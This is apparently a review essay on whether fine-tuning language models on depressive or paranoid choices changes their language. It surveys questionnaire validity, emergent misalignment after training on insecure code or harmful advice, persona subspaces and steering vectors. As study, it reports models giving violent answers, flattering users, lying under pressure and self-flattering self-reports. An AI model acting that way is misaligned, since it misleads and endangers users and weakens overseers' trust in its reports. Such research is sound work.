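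The benchmark also gives a reason not to rely on a single measure of how much a model has changed, such as the JSD. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the usual eight-question test. On the behaviour where the two models in a pair differed most, their shifts were typically 0.28 apart, four times what random variation between test items would produce. Models can change by the same amount in different ways, so the similar JSDs of the depression-trained and generic-negative models don't show that their texts are alike.

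### Do questionnaires for people measure anything in a model?

Milano and Marocco sensibly call their questionnaire results "structured probes rather than clinical measurements". A BDI score is informative about a person because researchers have compared such scores with diagnoses and other evidence in many people. Nobody has shown that these scores are similarly informative about a language model.

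Psychological tests in general, not only the BDI, are hard to interpret when a model takes them. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews research that applies such tests to models. Models often answer personality test items consistently, which in people would suggest a stable trait. Yet small changes in the wording or the order of the options can shift the answers, and some models agree with both a statement and its opposite. Well-known tests may also appear in the training data. The BDI has been in use for decades, so a model could have learned which answers indicate severe depression.

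Much of the consistency may come from models recognising what a test is about. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) built two profiles of values and personality for each of eight open-weight models. One came from standard questionnaires, and the other from the probabilities the model assigned to various replies to real users' questions. A group of 681 people had helped link those replies to values and traits. Two questionnaires on the same subject ranked a model's values or traits similarly, with average correlations of 0.74 and 0.77, but the correlations between the questionnaires and the replies averaged only 0.11 to 0.31. In people, by contrast, questionnaire profiles helped predict which replies a person identified with.

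The models' answers became less consistent when Song and colleagues reworded the questionnaire items to make their subject less obvious. BDI and GPTS items mention sadness, failure or persecution outright, so a model trained to find such content can easily find it again. A version of the BDI that described the same symptoms indirectly, through a full calendar or an unopened letter, would be a harder test.

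Agreement also varied between models. In Qwen 2.5, the family that Milano and Marocco used, questionnaires and replies correlated at 0.40 to 0.67 for the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.64 to 0.90 for the 72-billion-parameter version. The questionnaires may therefore be more informative about Milano and Marocco's 14-billion-parameter version than the averages suggest. But single correlations are very uncertain because there are only five personality traits to rank.

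Writing a questionnaire for language models doesn't solve the problem. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked models about typical chatbot habits, such as refusing too often or adding disclaimers. The answers were highly reliable, but their average correlation with people's ratings of the models' responses was only 0.09. The correlation for verbosity was higher, at 0.40.

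Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers steadier without making them match the intended personality profile. Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, fine-tuned five models on essays by people whose personality traits were known. Afterwards, the models' questionnaire answers varied 15 to 33 percent less, but the models rarely reproduced a full profile of five traits, each either high or low. The best score was three of the 32 possible profiles, from a model without fine-tuning, while guessing would get one right on average.

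Milano and Marocco's models acquired clear questionnaire profiles after training on choices between short statements, a task much like filling in a questionnaire. Rajput and colleagues trained their models on free prose, and those models did not acquire clear profiles. The two projects differ in many other ways, including the traits they targeted, but these results are what one would expect if the questionnaire scores were mostly near transfer.

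When a model answers questions about itself, it may be describing AI assistants in general. Blandfort and Pawar (*Strangers to Themselves*, September 2026) asked 12 models to predict how often they would, for example, give in to a user's pushback or lie under pressure. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions were almost uncorrelated with their behaviour (0.04 on average). Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" predicted the models' behaviour about as well (0.28), so most of what they reported about themselves was apparently general knowledge about AI assistants.

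The models also gave more flattering answers about themselves, with estimates for harmful behaviours 0.15 lower than for AI agents in general. A similar bias might explain some of the adaptive-choice model's low scores on the BDI and GPTS, but it can't explain the other models' high scores, which are unflattering.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found somewhat more support for questionnaires. They tested 11 models on four tasks and asked about attitudes and intentions towards each task. On three of the tasks, the answers correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average when both came from the same conversation, about as strongly as in people. Broad personality questions did not predict behaviour. When answers and behaviour came from separate conversations, the correlation collapsed for sycophancy but persisted for implicit bias, where the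 models' behaviour was stable across conversations.

A tendency that fine-tuning has stored in the weights should persist across conversations, so specific questions are a promising way to test the depression-trained model. A researcher could ask the model how likely it is to accept an invitation, then have it reply to one in a new conversation. If the reply matched the model's earlier answer, that would be better evidence of such a tendency than a BDI score.

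Blandfort and Pawar's approach also suggests a simple change to the BDI. The depression-trained model could answer it once for itself, once for an average person and once for someone described in the prompt as cheerful. If it chose the severe statements for all three, its score would reflect a habit of choosing such statements rather than a self-description. If it chose them for itself and the average person but not for the cheerful one, that would look more like a gloomy expectation that the model can still revise when given evidence.

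## Do other narrow training sets change behaviour as broadly?

Other kinds of narrow training often change models on prompts unlike the training data, which makes Milano and Marocco's claim more credible, but the size of the change varies widely. In one experiment, training on a hundred short opinions about music reversed a model's politics, while in another, training on thousands of examples of insecure code left most models unchanged. The experiments most similar to training on choices are the most relevant, though their results are less dramatic.

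### Training on decisions

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained models on choices and then asked them for something other than a choice. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of decision to make. "Macbeth", for instance, always chose between two condos. The options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each decision-maker had five random weights between −100 and +100. The better option was the one with the higher weighted sum:

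score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Here a₁ to a₅ are the option's values on the five attributes. If Macbeth's weight is 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, he prefers a small condo with high ceilings to a large one with low ceilings.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices, 50 by each decision-maker, without stating the weights. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute when choosing for Macbeth and the others. The answers correlated with the weights behind the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The weights were random, so the models could not have guessed them from common sense. Before fine-tuning, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01.

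Training on choices therefore changed how the models described those choices, although no training step had rewarded a description. In earlier work, models trained to take risks similarly described themselves as risk-seeking. But the new context was still close to the training data. The questions involved the same decision-makers and attributes, and only the form of the answer was new.

The design also couldn't reveal a general change in outlook, because the 100 sets of weights were random and each belonged to a named character. Milano and Marocco's scenarios all favour the same kind of choice, which should make it easier for a model to generalise beyond them.

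Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tested models much further from their training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a single economic game, the sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player cooperates or defects and the other sees that move before responding. One version of the model learned from 400 examples of selfish play, which maximises a player's own expected points. The other learned from 400 examples of "moral" play, which maximises

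½ × (expected points against a typical person) + ½ × (expected points against a copy of oneself)

Suppose two players earn 81 points each if both cooperate and 38 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 34. When the first player cooperates, a selfish second player defects to get 90 instead of 81. A moral second player cooperates, because two copies of a player who returns cooperation earn 81 each, while two copies of a player who exploits it earn an average of 62.

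After training, the selfish version never returned cooperation in this game, while the moral version did so 89 percent of the time and the original model 98 percent. The selfish version followed its rule much less closely in other games. In a trust game, where a selfish player would always keep the money, it returned money 55 percent of the time. In an ultimatum game, it always refused the most unequal offer, which gave it 15 points and the other player 85, although refusing left it with only 10. The original model accepted that offer 54 percent of the time, so training on selfish play had made this choice less selfish.

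Lu and colleagues then asked the models about a self-driving car that must sacrifice either its passengers or 20 pedestrians. All three answered that saving more lives was right, but they gave different ratings, from 0 to 100, for willingness to buy a car that would do so. The selfish version's ratings averaged 87.5 with a coworker on board and 20 with a family member. The moral version's averaged 67 and 66, close to the original model's 71 and 66. The selfish version's average of 20 had a standard deviation of 40, which is what results if a fifth of the ratings are 100 and the rest are 0. Like the extreme questionnaire ratings that Costa and Vicente found, such answers can make a change in preference look larger than it is.

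In the last test, two copies of a model set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Ordinary competition would lead to a price of 1.47 and a monopoly to 1.93. Under instructions that favoured high prices, the original model charged the most and the moral version the least. Under competitive instructions, the moral version often went slightly below 1.47. Its training formula implies that it should charge more than a selfish player, because it gives weight to the case where both firms charge the same price, and in that case each earns most at 1.93. The moral version may have learned something looser, such as being fair to customers. Each condition had only three runs, so the exact prices matter less than this reversal of the expected effect.

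Training on one game clearly affected choices in unrelated situations, but the formula behind the training data didn't reliably predict the direction of the change. By the same reasoning, a model trained on depressive choices might write gloomier text without having learned pessimism about control. Lu and colleagues also trained their model to write several lines of reasoning about strategy and self-interest before each answer, whereas Milano and Marocco trained theirs to produce only digits.

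### Harmless answers with a political slant

Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on sets of only 50 to 200 written answers, most of which looked harmless. Claude models wrote the economics sets by answering the same 200 questions from a right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced position. The answers are in dry academic prose and never mention a party or politician. Other sets cover subjects such as musical taste, food safety and workplace policy.

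The table shows how far the economics answers moved the judge's average rating on other subjects. Negative numbers are shifts to the right, on the scale from 0 to 1:

| Method and test questions | Right-leaning answers | Left-leaning answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, ten social and cultural topics | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| Fine-tuning, eight everyday topics | −0.13 | +0.14 |
| Fine-tuning, control questions | −0.02 | +0.05 |
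| Fine-tuning with generic data mixed in, ten topics | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| Five examples in the prompt, ten topics | −0.01 | about +0.15 |

The ten topics include criminal justice, the environment and health, while the everyday topics include food and leisure. Fine-tuning on balanced economics answers moved answers on the ten topics by only −0.05, so fine-tuning itself explains little of the shift.

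The effect also appeared without a judge. When the models chose between two written answers, left-leaning training raised the share of left-leaning choices from 70 to 86 percent, averaged over both orders of the options. On the Political Compass, a questionnaire written by people, the original model scored −8.4 for economic views and −8.1 for social views, which is far to the left and strongly libertarian. After training on 100 short answers that expressed conservative-coded tastes, such as a preference for country music, it scored +3.4 and +6.1.

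Economics training hardly changed answers to the control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. This suggests that the change was ideological, but a question about jigsaws also leaves little room for a political answer. The control questions for the food-safety models left more room for change. One of these models was trained on accurate answers written in the tone of a wellness magazine, and its control answers moved by 0.27 towards credulous on a scale from scientific to credulous. It also became less likely to challenge users with dangerous delusions, with its score falling from 0.74 to 0.58. A tone can therefore spread even when the facts in the training data are correct. This is probably the closest parallel to a spreading mood, although the model was trained on whole paragraphs rather than choices.

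Graham and colleagues also tested how much of the shift few-shot prompting could produce without training. They put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt and told it to keep the same style and values on all topics. On new economics questions, this produced most of the effect of fine-tuning (−0.21 compared with −0.26 for the right-leaning set). They concluded that on other topics, prompting shows the direction of the change but less of its size. The table supports this for left-leaning answers. For right-leaning ones, the average effect of prompting was close to zero, so even the direction was hard to see. GPT-4.1 already leans left, which may make it easier to shift further left.

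A researcher could use the same method to preview the effect of fine-tuning on depressive choices with little compute, by placing five scenarios with such choices before "I feel". If "tired" became more likely as the next word, fine-tuning would probably have a similar or larger effect. A negative result would be little evidence that fine-tuning has no effect, as the right-leaning examples show.

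Mixing 200 generic questions and answers into the 200 economics examples reduced the spillover but didn't always prevent it. The left-leaning model still shifted significantly on all ten topics, while the right-leaning model did so on only two. Milano and Marocco trained on scenarios alone, which likely favours a broad effect. A developer whose training data included some depressive choices among ordinary conversations might see a much smaller effect.

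The results were weaker for Gemma 3, an open-weight model with 12 billion parameters, about the size of Milano and Marocco's models. Training on left-leaning economics answers moved its open-ended text by +0.09, and training on right-leaning ones moved it by −0.04. But training on balanced answers moved it by −0.06, so the right-leaning content had no visible effect of its own. When Gemma picked between written options, right-leaning training did have a larger effect than balanced training (−0.18 compared with −0.07). This difference appeared in Gemma's choices but not in its open-ended text, which is another reason not to infer a change in text from questionnaire answers.

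### Insecure code and its replications

The best-known case of narrow training with broad effects is the emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues found after training GPT-4o on insecure code. The often-quoted rate of 20 percent misaligned answers comes from eight questions that they selected because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower rate is a better guide to how the model answers in general. Likewise, "I feel" is Milano and Marocco's clearest example but may not be typical.

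Betley and colleagues' educational-code control behaved well, which they took as evidence that the apparent intent behind the code caused the misalignment. Nadaf's did not, and he cites Dickson's 2025 study of open-weight models, in which the educational-code control also gave significantly more misaligned answers than the original model.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models of 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, with two random seeds. They then gave the models 240 sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". These resemble the Rotter stems, but the models wrote whole completions and a judge scored them from 0 to 10. After training on secure code, the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, completed the sentence about betrayal by ending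 the friendship, while after training on insecure code it described threatening the person with a gun.

Only two of the 12 models were significantly more misaligned on both seeds after fine-tuning on insecure code, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others changed significantly on one seed. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.1 and 4.4 points worse than its secure-code version, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is closely related to Milano and Marocco's Llama model, hardly differed. gpt-oss-20b, which generated Milano and Marocco's scenarios, was slightly better aligned after insecure code than secure code.

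The subject of the training matters too, so these results don't necessarily mean that models with 8 or 14 billion parameters are too small for a broad shift. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became more misaligned. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar effects in four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. After training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers to the usual eight questions between 17 and 35 percent of the time. Training on good advice about the same subjects produced almost no misaligned answers.

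Medical advice is closer than code to questions about harm and safety, so training on it may have a larger effect partly because it carries over to similar topics. Depressive choices are similarly close to sentences that begin "I feel", so a model of modest size could complete those sentences very differently after training without becoming gloomier about unrelated things.

When misalignment appeared also depended on the training subject. In the runs where insecure code caused misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93 percent of the coding task before it appeared. Stopping early avoided misalignment in five of seven cases while keeping at least 90 percent of what the models would have learned. With medical advice, misalignment appeared after about 39 percent of the learning, and stopping early never kept 90 percent. Milano and Marocco could check which pattern their models follow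 by saving them at intervals during the 375 training steps. If "tired" became more likely only after the model had learned to choose correctly in new scenarios, a shorter run might have avoided most of the spillover.

### Can the amount of transfer be predicted?

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found a fairly regular relation between how strongly a model learns a behaviour and how far that behaviour spreads. They fine-tuned five models, including the two that Milano and Marocco used, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained some versions to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and others to flatter users in legal or medical conversations. They then measured how often each behaviour appeared on the training topic and on new ones, such as home repairs.

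The relation becomes a straight line when each rate is converted to a probit, the point on a standard normal curve below which that share of the curve lies. A rate of 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 98 percent about 2. The line is then

probit(rate on new topic) ≈ α + β × probit(rate on training topic)

For a given pair of topics, roughly the same line fitted all five models, and training for longer or at a different learning rate mostly moved a model along it. The line also predicted results for models left out of the fit. It typically explained 94 percent of the variation for flattery, but only 67 percent for unsafe advice.

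Which layers the researchers trained made a clearer difference. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and they tried training only three consecutive ones. From medical advice to home repairs, the slope β was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. The following table uses those slopes with an invented intercept of −1.5 for both:

| Unsafe answers on the training topic | New topic, first three layers trained | New topic, last three layers trained |
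|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 7% |
| 84% | 19% | 13% |
| 98% | 41% | 22% |
| 99.9% | 65% | 35% |

Training only the last layers nearly halves the spread at the bottom of the table, even though the model learns the trained behaviour just as well. Averaged across the models, training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three for all ten pairs of topics that involved unsafe advice. For flattery, the choice of layers made almost no difference, and the behaviour was about as common on new topics as on the training topic.

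The rows also show that most of the spread can come with the last few percentage points of learning. When a model's rate on the training topic rises from 84 to 99.9 percent, its rate on the new topic more than triples if the first layers are trained. This may help explain why misalignment appeared so late in Schreiber and Goldstein's coding runs. It is also a concern for Milano and Marocco's design, which pushes the model towards uniformly maladaptive choices.

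Nobody knows whether training on depressive choices would affect a model's other behaviour the way training on unsafe advice does, or the way training on flattery does. Flattery is a way of responding that fits any subject, and the same could be true of a depressive outlook. Researchers could find out by training only the last three layers of Qwen on the depression data. If the model still chose depressive options but completed "I feel" as it did before training, that would show that a model can learn the choices without the wider change in its text.

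### Human-written and synthetic data

All of Milano and Marocco's scenarios came from a language model, so it matters whether training on synthetic text changes behaviour more broadly than training on human text. Vetter and colleagues ran one of the few direct comparisons. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated internal features linked to misaligned characters, and many of these were about villains, domination or manipulation. They then built two kinds of training set from the documents. For the first, a model cleaned up the human text, kept its content and tone, and paired it with a suitable request. For the second, a model wrote a new question and answer, using each document only as inspiration.

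Training on the human text did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6 percent, in a model that was incoherent in 32 percent of its answers. The synthetic pairs produced rates of up to about 11 percent with far less incoherence. The content of the pairs also affected the rate. Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4 percent of the time after training on pairs based on the selected documents, compared with 4.0 percent for pairs based on random documents.

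Human text might still have this effect. Web documents are not written as replies, and training on them made many answers too incoherent to count as misaligned. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from the effect of a language model's phrasing.

A smaller experiment by Graham and colleagues suggests that the format may be the more important of the two. They trained GPT-4.1 on questions and answers published by think tanks, keeping the answers word for word. The 147 right-leaning examples moved the model's answers by −0.07 on average, and the 92 left-leaning ones by +0.11. These shifts are smaller than those from the synthetic economics sets, but they went in the expected direction without any synthetic text. However, the material was openly political and covered some of the test topics, and a political shift isn't the same as misalignment.

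In Milano and Marocco's data, the synthetic sentences are in the input and the target is only a digit. A language model's phrasing could still matter if it makes depressive options unusually uniform and easy to recognise. To test this, researchers could ask people to rewrite the options in their own words and train again. A similar shift after "I feel" would show that the effect doesn't depend on a language model's style. Models can also pick up hidden traits from synthetic text written by a copy of themselves, but this is less of a concern here because gpt-oss-20b belongs to a different family from Llama and Qwen.

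### What to expect from depressed and paranoid choices

A shift on emotional stems looks fairly likely because the training data point in one direction, their subject is close to the test's, and other behaviours have spread to new topics in both of Milano and Marocco's models. Plunkett and colleagues' results also make it plausible that training on choices alone can affect other kinds of output.

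The size of the shift is harder to predict. All the experiments that produced large changes in open-ended text rewarded written sentences or code, and none trained a model only to print a digit. A digit carries very little information, so an effect much smaller than the political shifts in GPT-4.1 would not be surprising.

Gloomier text on neutral subjects seems less likely, but the wellness-magazine model shows that it is possible. The gloom could appear when a model is asked to describe a street or a meal.

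Graham and colleagues' results also suggest that the depression-trained and adaptive-choice models might not be equally robust to added generic data. GPT-4.1 already leaned left, and its left-leaning shift survived such data much better than its right-leaning shift. If chat models are cheerful by default, mixing ordinary conversations into the training should weaken the shift towards "tired" more than the shift towards "grateful". Milano and Marocco could check this by retraining both models with the same generic data and comparing each with the original.

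## Why would training on choices change language?

Results from other narrow training sets make it plausible that the depression-trained model would write differently, but they don't explain how a loss computed on single digits could change the word the model writes after "I feel". Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, mostly for other kinds of training, but nobody has tested any of them on the depression-trained or paranoia-trained models.

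### Embodied semantics

Milano and Marocco call their own explanation embodied semantics. They borrow two ideas about human thought. The neurophysiologist Germund Hesslow proposed that conscious thought is simulated behaviour and perception, and the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argued that concepts are grounded in simulations of bodily experience. On this view, the concept of sadness includes heaviness, slowness and withdrawal.

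To predict that someone will stay in bed, turn down a party and ignore a message, a language model could memorise each case separately, or it could represent one underlying state, such as exhaustion, that leads to all three choices. Milano and Marocco argue that the gloomy language emerges because it is "the most efficient predictive model for a depressed agent's actions".

The efficiency argument is sensible and doesn't depend on Hesslow or Barsalou. A model has less to store if one hidden cause accounts for 1,000 targets. But that cause needn't be an emotional state, since a rule such as "prefer the bleakest sentence" is also compact.

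Milano and Marocco describe the link between choices and language as bidirectional, but they tested only whether choices affect language. They say they chose to study only the models' outputs, and point out that psychiatry also infers hidden conditions from behaviour, interviews and questionnaires. That comparison is weaker for a model with public weights, because any researcher can record its internal activations, and most of the rival explanations come from researchers who did so.

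### A constant push towards one concept

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied a training task much like Milano and Marocco's. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on scenarios that each offered a risky and a safe option. They trained one version to always choose the risky option and another to always choose the safe one, but the data never labelled the options as risky or safe. They then tested whether each model could identify itself as risk-seeking or cautious.

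Their explanation depends on how a model stores its intermediate results. At every position in the text, the network keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. At the end, the model computes the logit of each token i roughly as

zᵢ = uᵢ · h

where h is the final list and uᵢ is a fixed list of the same length for that token. A steering vector v is a constant list added to the residual stream, whatever the text says.

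A LoRA adapter multiplies the incoming activations by BA, so what it adds normally depends on the text. Wang and colleagues put an adapter in a single layer and recorded what it added at the last 20 tokens of a training scenario about a decision involving risk and at the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They compared these 40 additions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Nearly all the absolute values were close to 1, so the additions lay along almost the same line in both texts, although absolute values hide whether any pointed in opposite directions and cosine similarity ignores differences in length.

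Next, they looked for the tokens whose lists uᵢ matched this direction best. For the model trained on safe choices, the top ten tokens at layer 22 included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, but also "clarinet", so interpreting them takes some judgement.

The researchers also trained a steering vector directly, with all the original weights frozen, and added it only at the last position before the answer. This vector worked about as well as LoRA on the self-description test. They suggest that the original model already represents concepts such as caution and uses them in many tasks, and that both kinds of training find a vector that activates the concept.

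A vector for low mood would change the completion of "I feel" in a simple way. Suppose it acts at the top of the network, lowers the logit of "grateful" by 1, raises that of "tired" by 1 and leaves "like" alone:

| Next word | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grateful | 2 | 1 | 42% | 16% |
| like | 2 | 2 | 42% | 42% |
| tired | 1 | 2 | 16% | 42% |

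The odds of "tired" against "grateful" rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. After "The capital of France is", the same vector also raises the logit of "tired" by 1. But if the logit of "Paris" starts 12 higher, the probability of "tired" rises only from about 6 in a million to 17 in a million. Adding the same vector on every prompt can therefore change the text mainly where mood words were already likely. In a real model, the vector would probably enter at a middle layer, and later layers could amplify or cancel it.

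The same constant vector must also help the model find the right digit in every scenario. An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests how it might do this. When they trained Gemma to take risks only if the prompt contained a trigger, a constant vector at the last position was enough to produce this behaviour. Their preliminary evidence suggests that the vector works through attention, the mechanism by which one position collects information from earlier ones. When they restored the original attention queries, which determine what the last position collects, the trigger stopped working. In the depression-trained model, a constant vector might make the last position collect more from phrases such as "bring everyone down", and so favour that option's number. After "I feel" there are no options, but the vector would still be present and could favour "tired".

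This is the clearest account of how training on digits could change words, but the evidence has gaps. Describing one's own attitude to risk is closer to the training than completing a sentence about feelings is. The models trained with a trigger also failed to report it, and did worse at this than the original model. Wang and colleagues looked for a constant direction only in single-layer adapters, while Milano and Marocco put adapters on all the linear layers. In a task about unnamed mathematical functions, repeated training runs produced quite different vectors, so there may be no single "depression vector".

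### A different author

Nadaf proposed an explanation based on personas and tested it on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one of Milano and Marocco's two models. He suggests that a model learns to represent who is writing because an author's traits tend to carry over from one subject to another. Someone reckless about medicine, for example, is often reckless about money too. Narrow training data would then serve as evidence about the author and change the model's representation of the author on every subject.

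Training on depressive choices might change a model's language by raising the probability it assigns to the author being despondent. Suppose that probability starts at 5 percent, and that a despondent person picks the withdrawn option 80 percent of the time, while anyone else picks it 20 percent of the time. One withdrawn choice raises the probability to 17 percent, and three raise it to 77 percent. A model that assigns a high probability to a despondent author would naturally continue "I feel" with "tired".

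Nadaf looked for a representation of the author in the model before any fine-tuning. He had the original model write a response and then process it twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt that described the speaker as carefully cautious. The response was the same both times, so any difference in its activations came from the description of the speaker. For each of four domains, he extracted four main directions from the 5,120-dimensional activations. The sets of directions overlapped by 51 percent on average, compared with less than 0.1 percent for random sets.

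Such a set of directions defines a subspace. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular directions of length one, then

h′ = h − UUᵀh

removes everything in the activations that lies along them. Nadaf applied this operation throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice. In a separate experiment, he added the persona directions to the original model:

| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned normally | 27.7% |
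| Fine-tuned with the persona subspace removed | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned with a random subspace removed | 27.5% |
| Original model with the persona directions added, highest dose in the planned range | 45.4% |

This is strong evidence that the subspace can carry broad misalignment. But removing the subspace also eliminated the narrow lesson, as the model's score for bad advice on the training topic fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a model that learned the lesson without generalising it from one that could no longer represent a bad character at all. A similar experiment with the depression data would be more informative if the model still learned to pick the depressive options.

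Intervening after training worked much less well. When Nadaf removed the subspace while a fine-tuned model was writing, misalignment fell by only 36 percent. Three attempts to edit the finished weights failed. In one, the persona component accounted for 0.3 percent of the weight change, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment. In another, Nadaf removed the persona directions from weights that write to the residual stream. The edited model became misaligned again at the same injected dose as the unedited one, and when he measured the persona representation again, about 97 percent of it lay inside the subspace he had removed. All three edits used the same method to translate activation directions into weights, so a different method might still work.

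Much of the change caused by fine-tuning was unrelated to a bad persona. Training on a harmless mixture from four domains raised the log probability of misaligned continuations by 115 nats, almost as much as the 128 nats from a harmful mixture. Yet the judge rated 1 percent of answers as misaligned after the harmless mixture and 27 percent after the harmful one. The random-choice model may be similar, because its next-token distribution also moved a long way even though its training choices had no pattern to learn. The persona account therefore needs to explain the rise of words such as "tired", but not the entire Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD).

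On this account, Milano and Marocco's explicit instruction to choose the maladaptive option should also have weakened the shift. When the prompt asks for that option, a cheerful person would choose it too. If cheerful and despondent people both pick it 95 percent of the time, the probability that the author is despondent stays at 5 percent after the choice. Nadaf found early evidence for such an effect. Adding text that made bad behaviour unsurprising reduced how far the first training step pushed the model towards misalignment, but he didn't continue the training to see whether the final model was better.

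In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended the persona account to explain why some trained behaviours appear mainly under the prompt used in training. They propose that a default persona, roughly the helpful assistant, influences the model under every prompt, so training that changes this persona affects behaviour under many other prompts. They trained 120 models on four behaviours, such as flattering users or mentioning goblins, under 15 system prompts. The further a system prompt moved the original model's activations from their default state, the more the behaviour was confined to that prompt. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

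They also tested this by intervention. They trained a model to respond to a "playful" system prompt as it would by default before teaching it flattery under that prompt. The gap in flattery between the playful prompt and other prompts shrank from 26.0 to 5.6 points. In Milano and Marocco's training, the instruction to choose maladaptively could have acted like such a system prompt. If it moved the models far from their default state, the training should have had less effect on their responses to "I feel". Researchers could measure how far the instruction moved the original models if they had its exact wording.

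Zhao and colleagues found that behaviours that spread widely depended more than others on activations at the tokens that open the assistant's turn. These tokens are the same in every chat but absent when a model receives "I feel" as raw text. If the shift towards "tired" were equally large with and without the chat format, activations at those tokens couldn't be its only cause.

### Symptoms that activate one another

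Training on choices might also change language if symptoms keep one another going, as in the network theory of mental disorders. Lee and colleagues looked for such links between symptoms in twelve models and reported mainly on Qwen3-32B. They trained a small extra network to find directions in the activations for twelve symptoms. Six were symptoms of depression, such as guilt and low self-esteem, and six were symptoms of mania, such as grandiosity and risk-seeking. They could then activate one symptom by steering along its direction and measure the others.

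The model answered 30 questions about the symptoms in each of 50 rounds. For each new answer, it received only the other 29 answers from the previous round, so it couldn't copy its own earlier answer. During the first 25 rounds, the researchers steered one symptom. This also activated other symptoms, mostly of the same disorder, and many stayed active after the steering stopped.

The weights never changed, so only the earlier answers in the prompt could have carried the symptoms forward. A model that adds a gloomy answer to 29 gloomy ones may just be keeping the text consistent. To address this objection, Lee and colleagues activated either one symptom or several together, then instructed the model to respond normally. After they accounted for activation strength, the instruction worked less well against several symptoms than against one, although most models below 4 billion parameters showed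 the reverse. They argue that if the model were just keeping the text consistent, a single symptom would be harder to suppress, because it makes for more coherent text. That is reasonable, but a prompt full of mutually supporting complaints could also be coherent.

Steering also changed decisions. In one simulation, the model could help, avoid or criticise someone who needed help. In another, it could cooperate with or threaten another player. Steering it towards a negative bias made it less helpful and more aggressive, deceptive, apologetic and avoidant. This mixture looks more like general negativity than depression. Still, the result shows that steering along a direction linked to symptoms in text can affect choices. Milano and Marocco didn't test this half of the bidirectional link.

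If training on some symptoms activates others, the depression-trained model should also give severe answers about sleep and appetite, which were not in its training data. Its high anxiety score fits this. But in Lee and colleagues' experiment, symptoms spread from one response to the next. The network account therefore doesn't explain why the first word after "I feel" changes, since no response comes before it. It predicts that the model's text would become gloomier, or cover more symptoms, as a conversation continues. Paranoia was not among the twelve symptoms.

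### Does a mood change choices?

If choices and language depend on a shared state, putting a model in a mood should change what it chooses. Ho, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (July 2026) with the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws 100 times from four decks of cards. Two decks pay $100 a draw but lose money in the long run, while the other two pay $50 a draw and make money. Before playing, the model imagined a scene that would cause an emotion such as anger or sadness, without naming the emotion. The scene stayed in its context as it played.

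On average, the emotions had no significant effect on the choices, but anger affected them in some combinations of model and agent design. With the simplest design, Qwen2.5-7B settled on one deck about 11 rounds earlier after the angry scene (p = 0.0003), whereas gpt-oss-20b settled later. The Qwen result is unlikely to be due to chance, even though Ho and colleagues compared twelve combinations. But anger didn't consistently make later choices better or worse.

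A simpler task produced much larger effects. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B reason before choosing between a certain sum and a gamble. When prompted to feel afraid, the model almost never gambled, whatever the odds and stakes. It reasoned calmly about how a frightened person should choose, so the prompt apparently worked more like an instruction than a mood.

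Steering vectors for fear made the model's reasoning sound anxious. They reduced gambling less than prompting did, and less reliably, though the choices still depended on the payoffs. Prompting for sadness made the model avoid unknown odds more, while steering for sadness made it avoid them less, which is also how sadness affects people.

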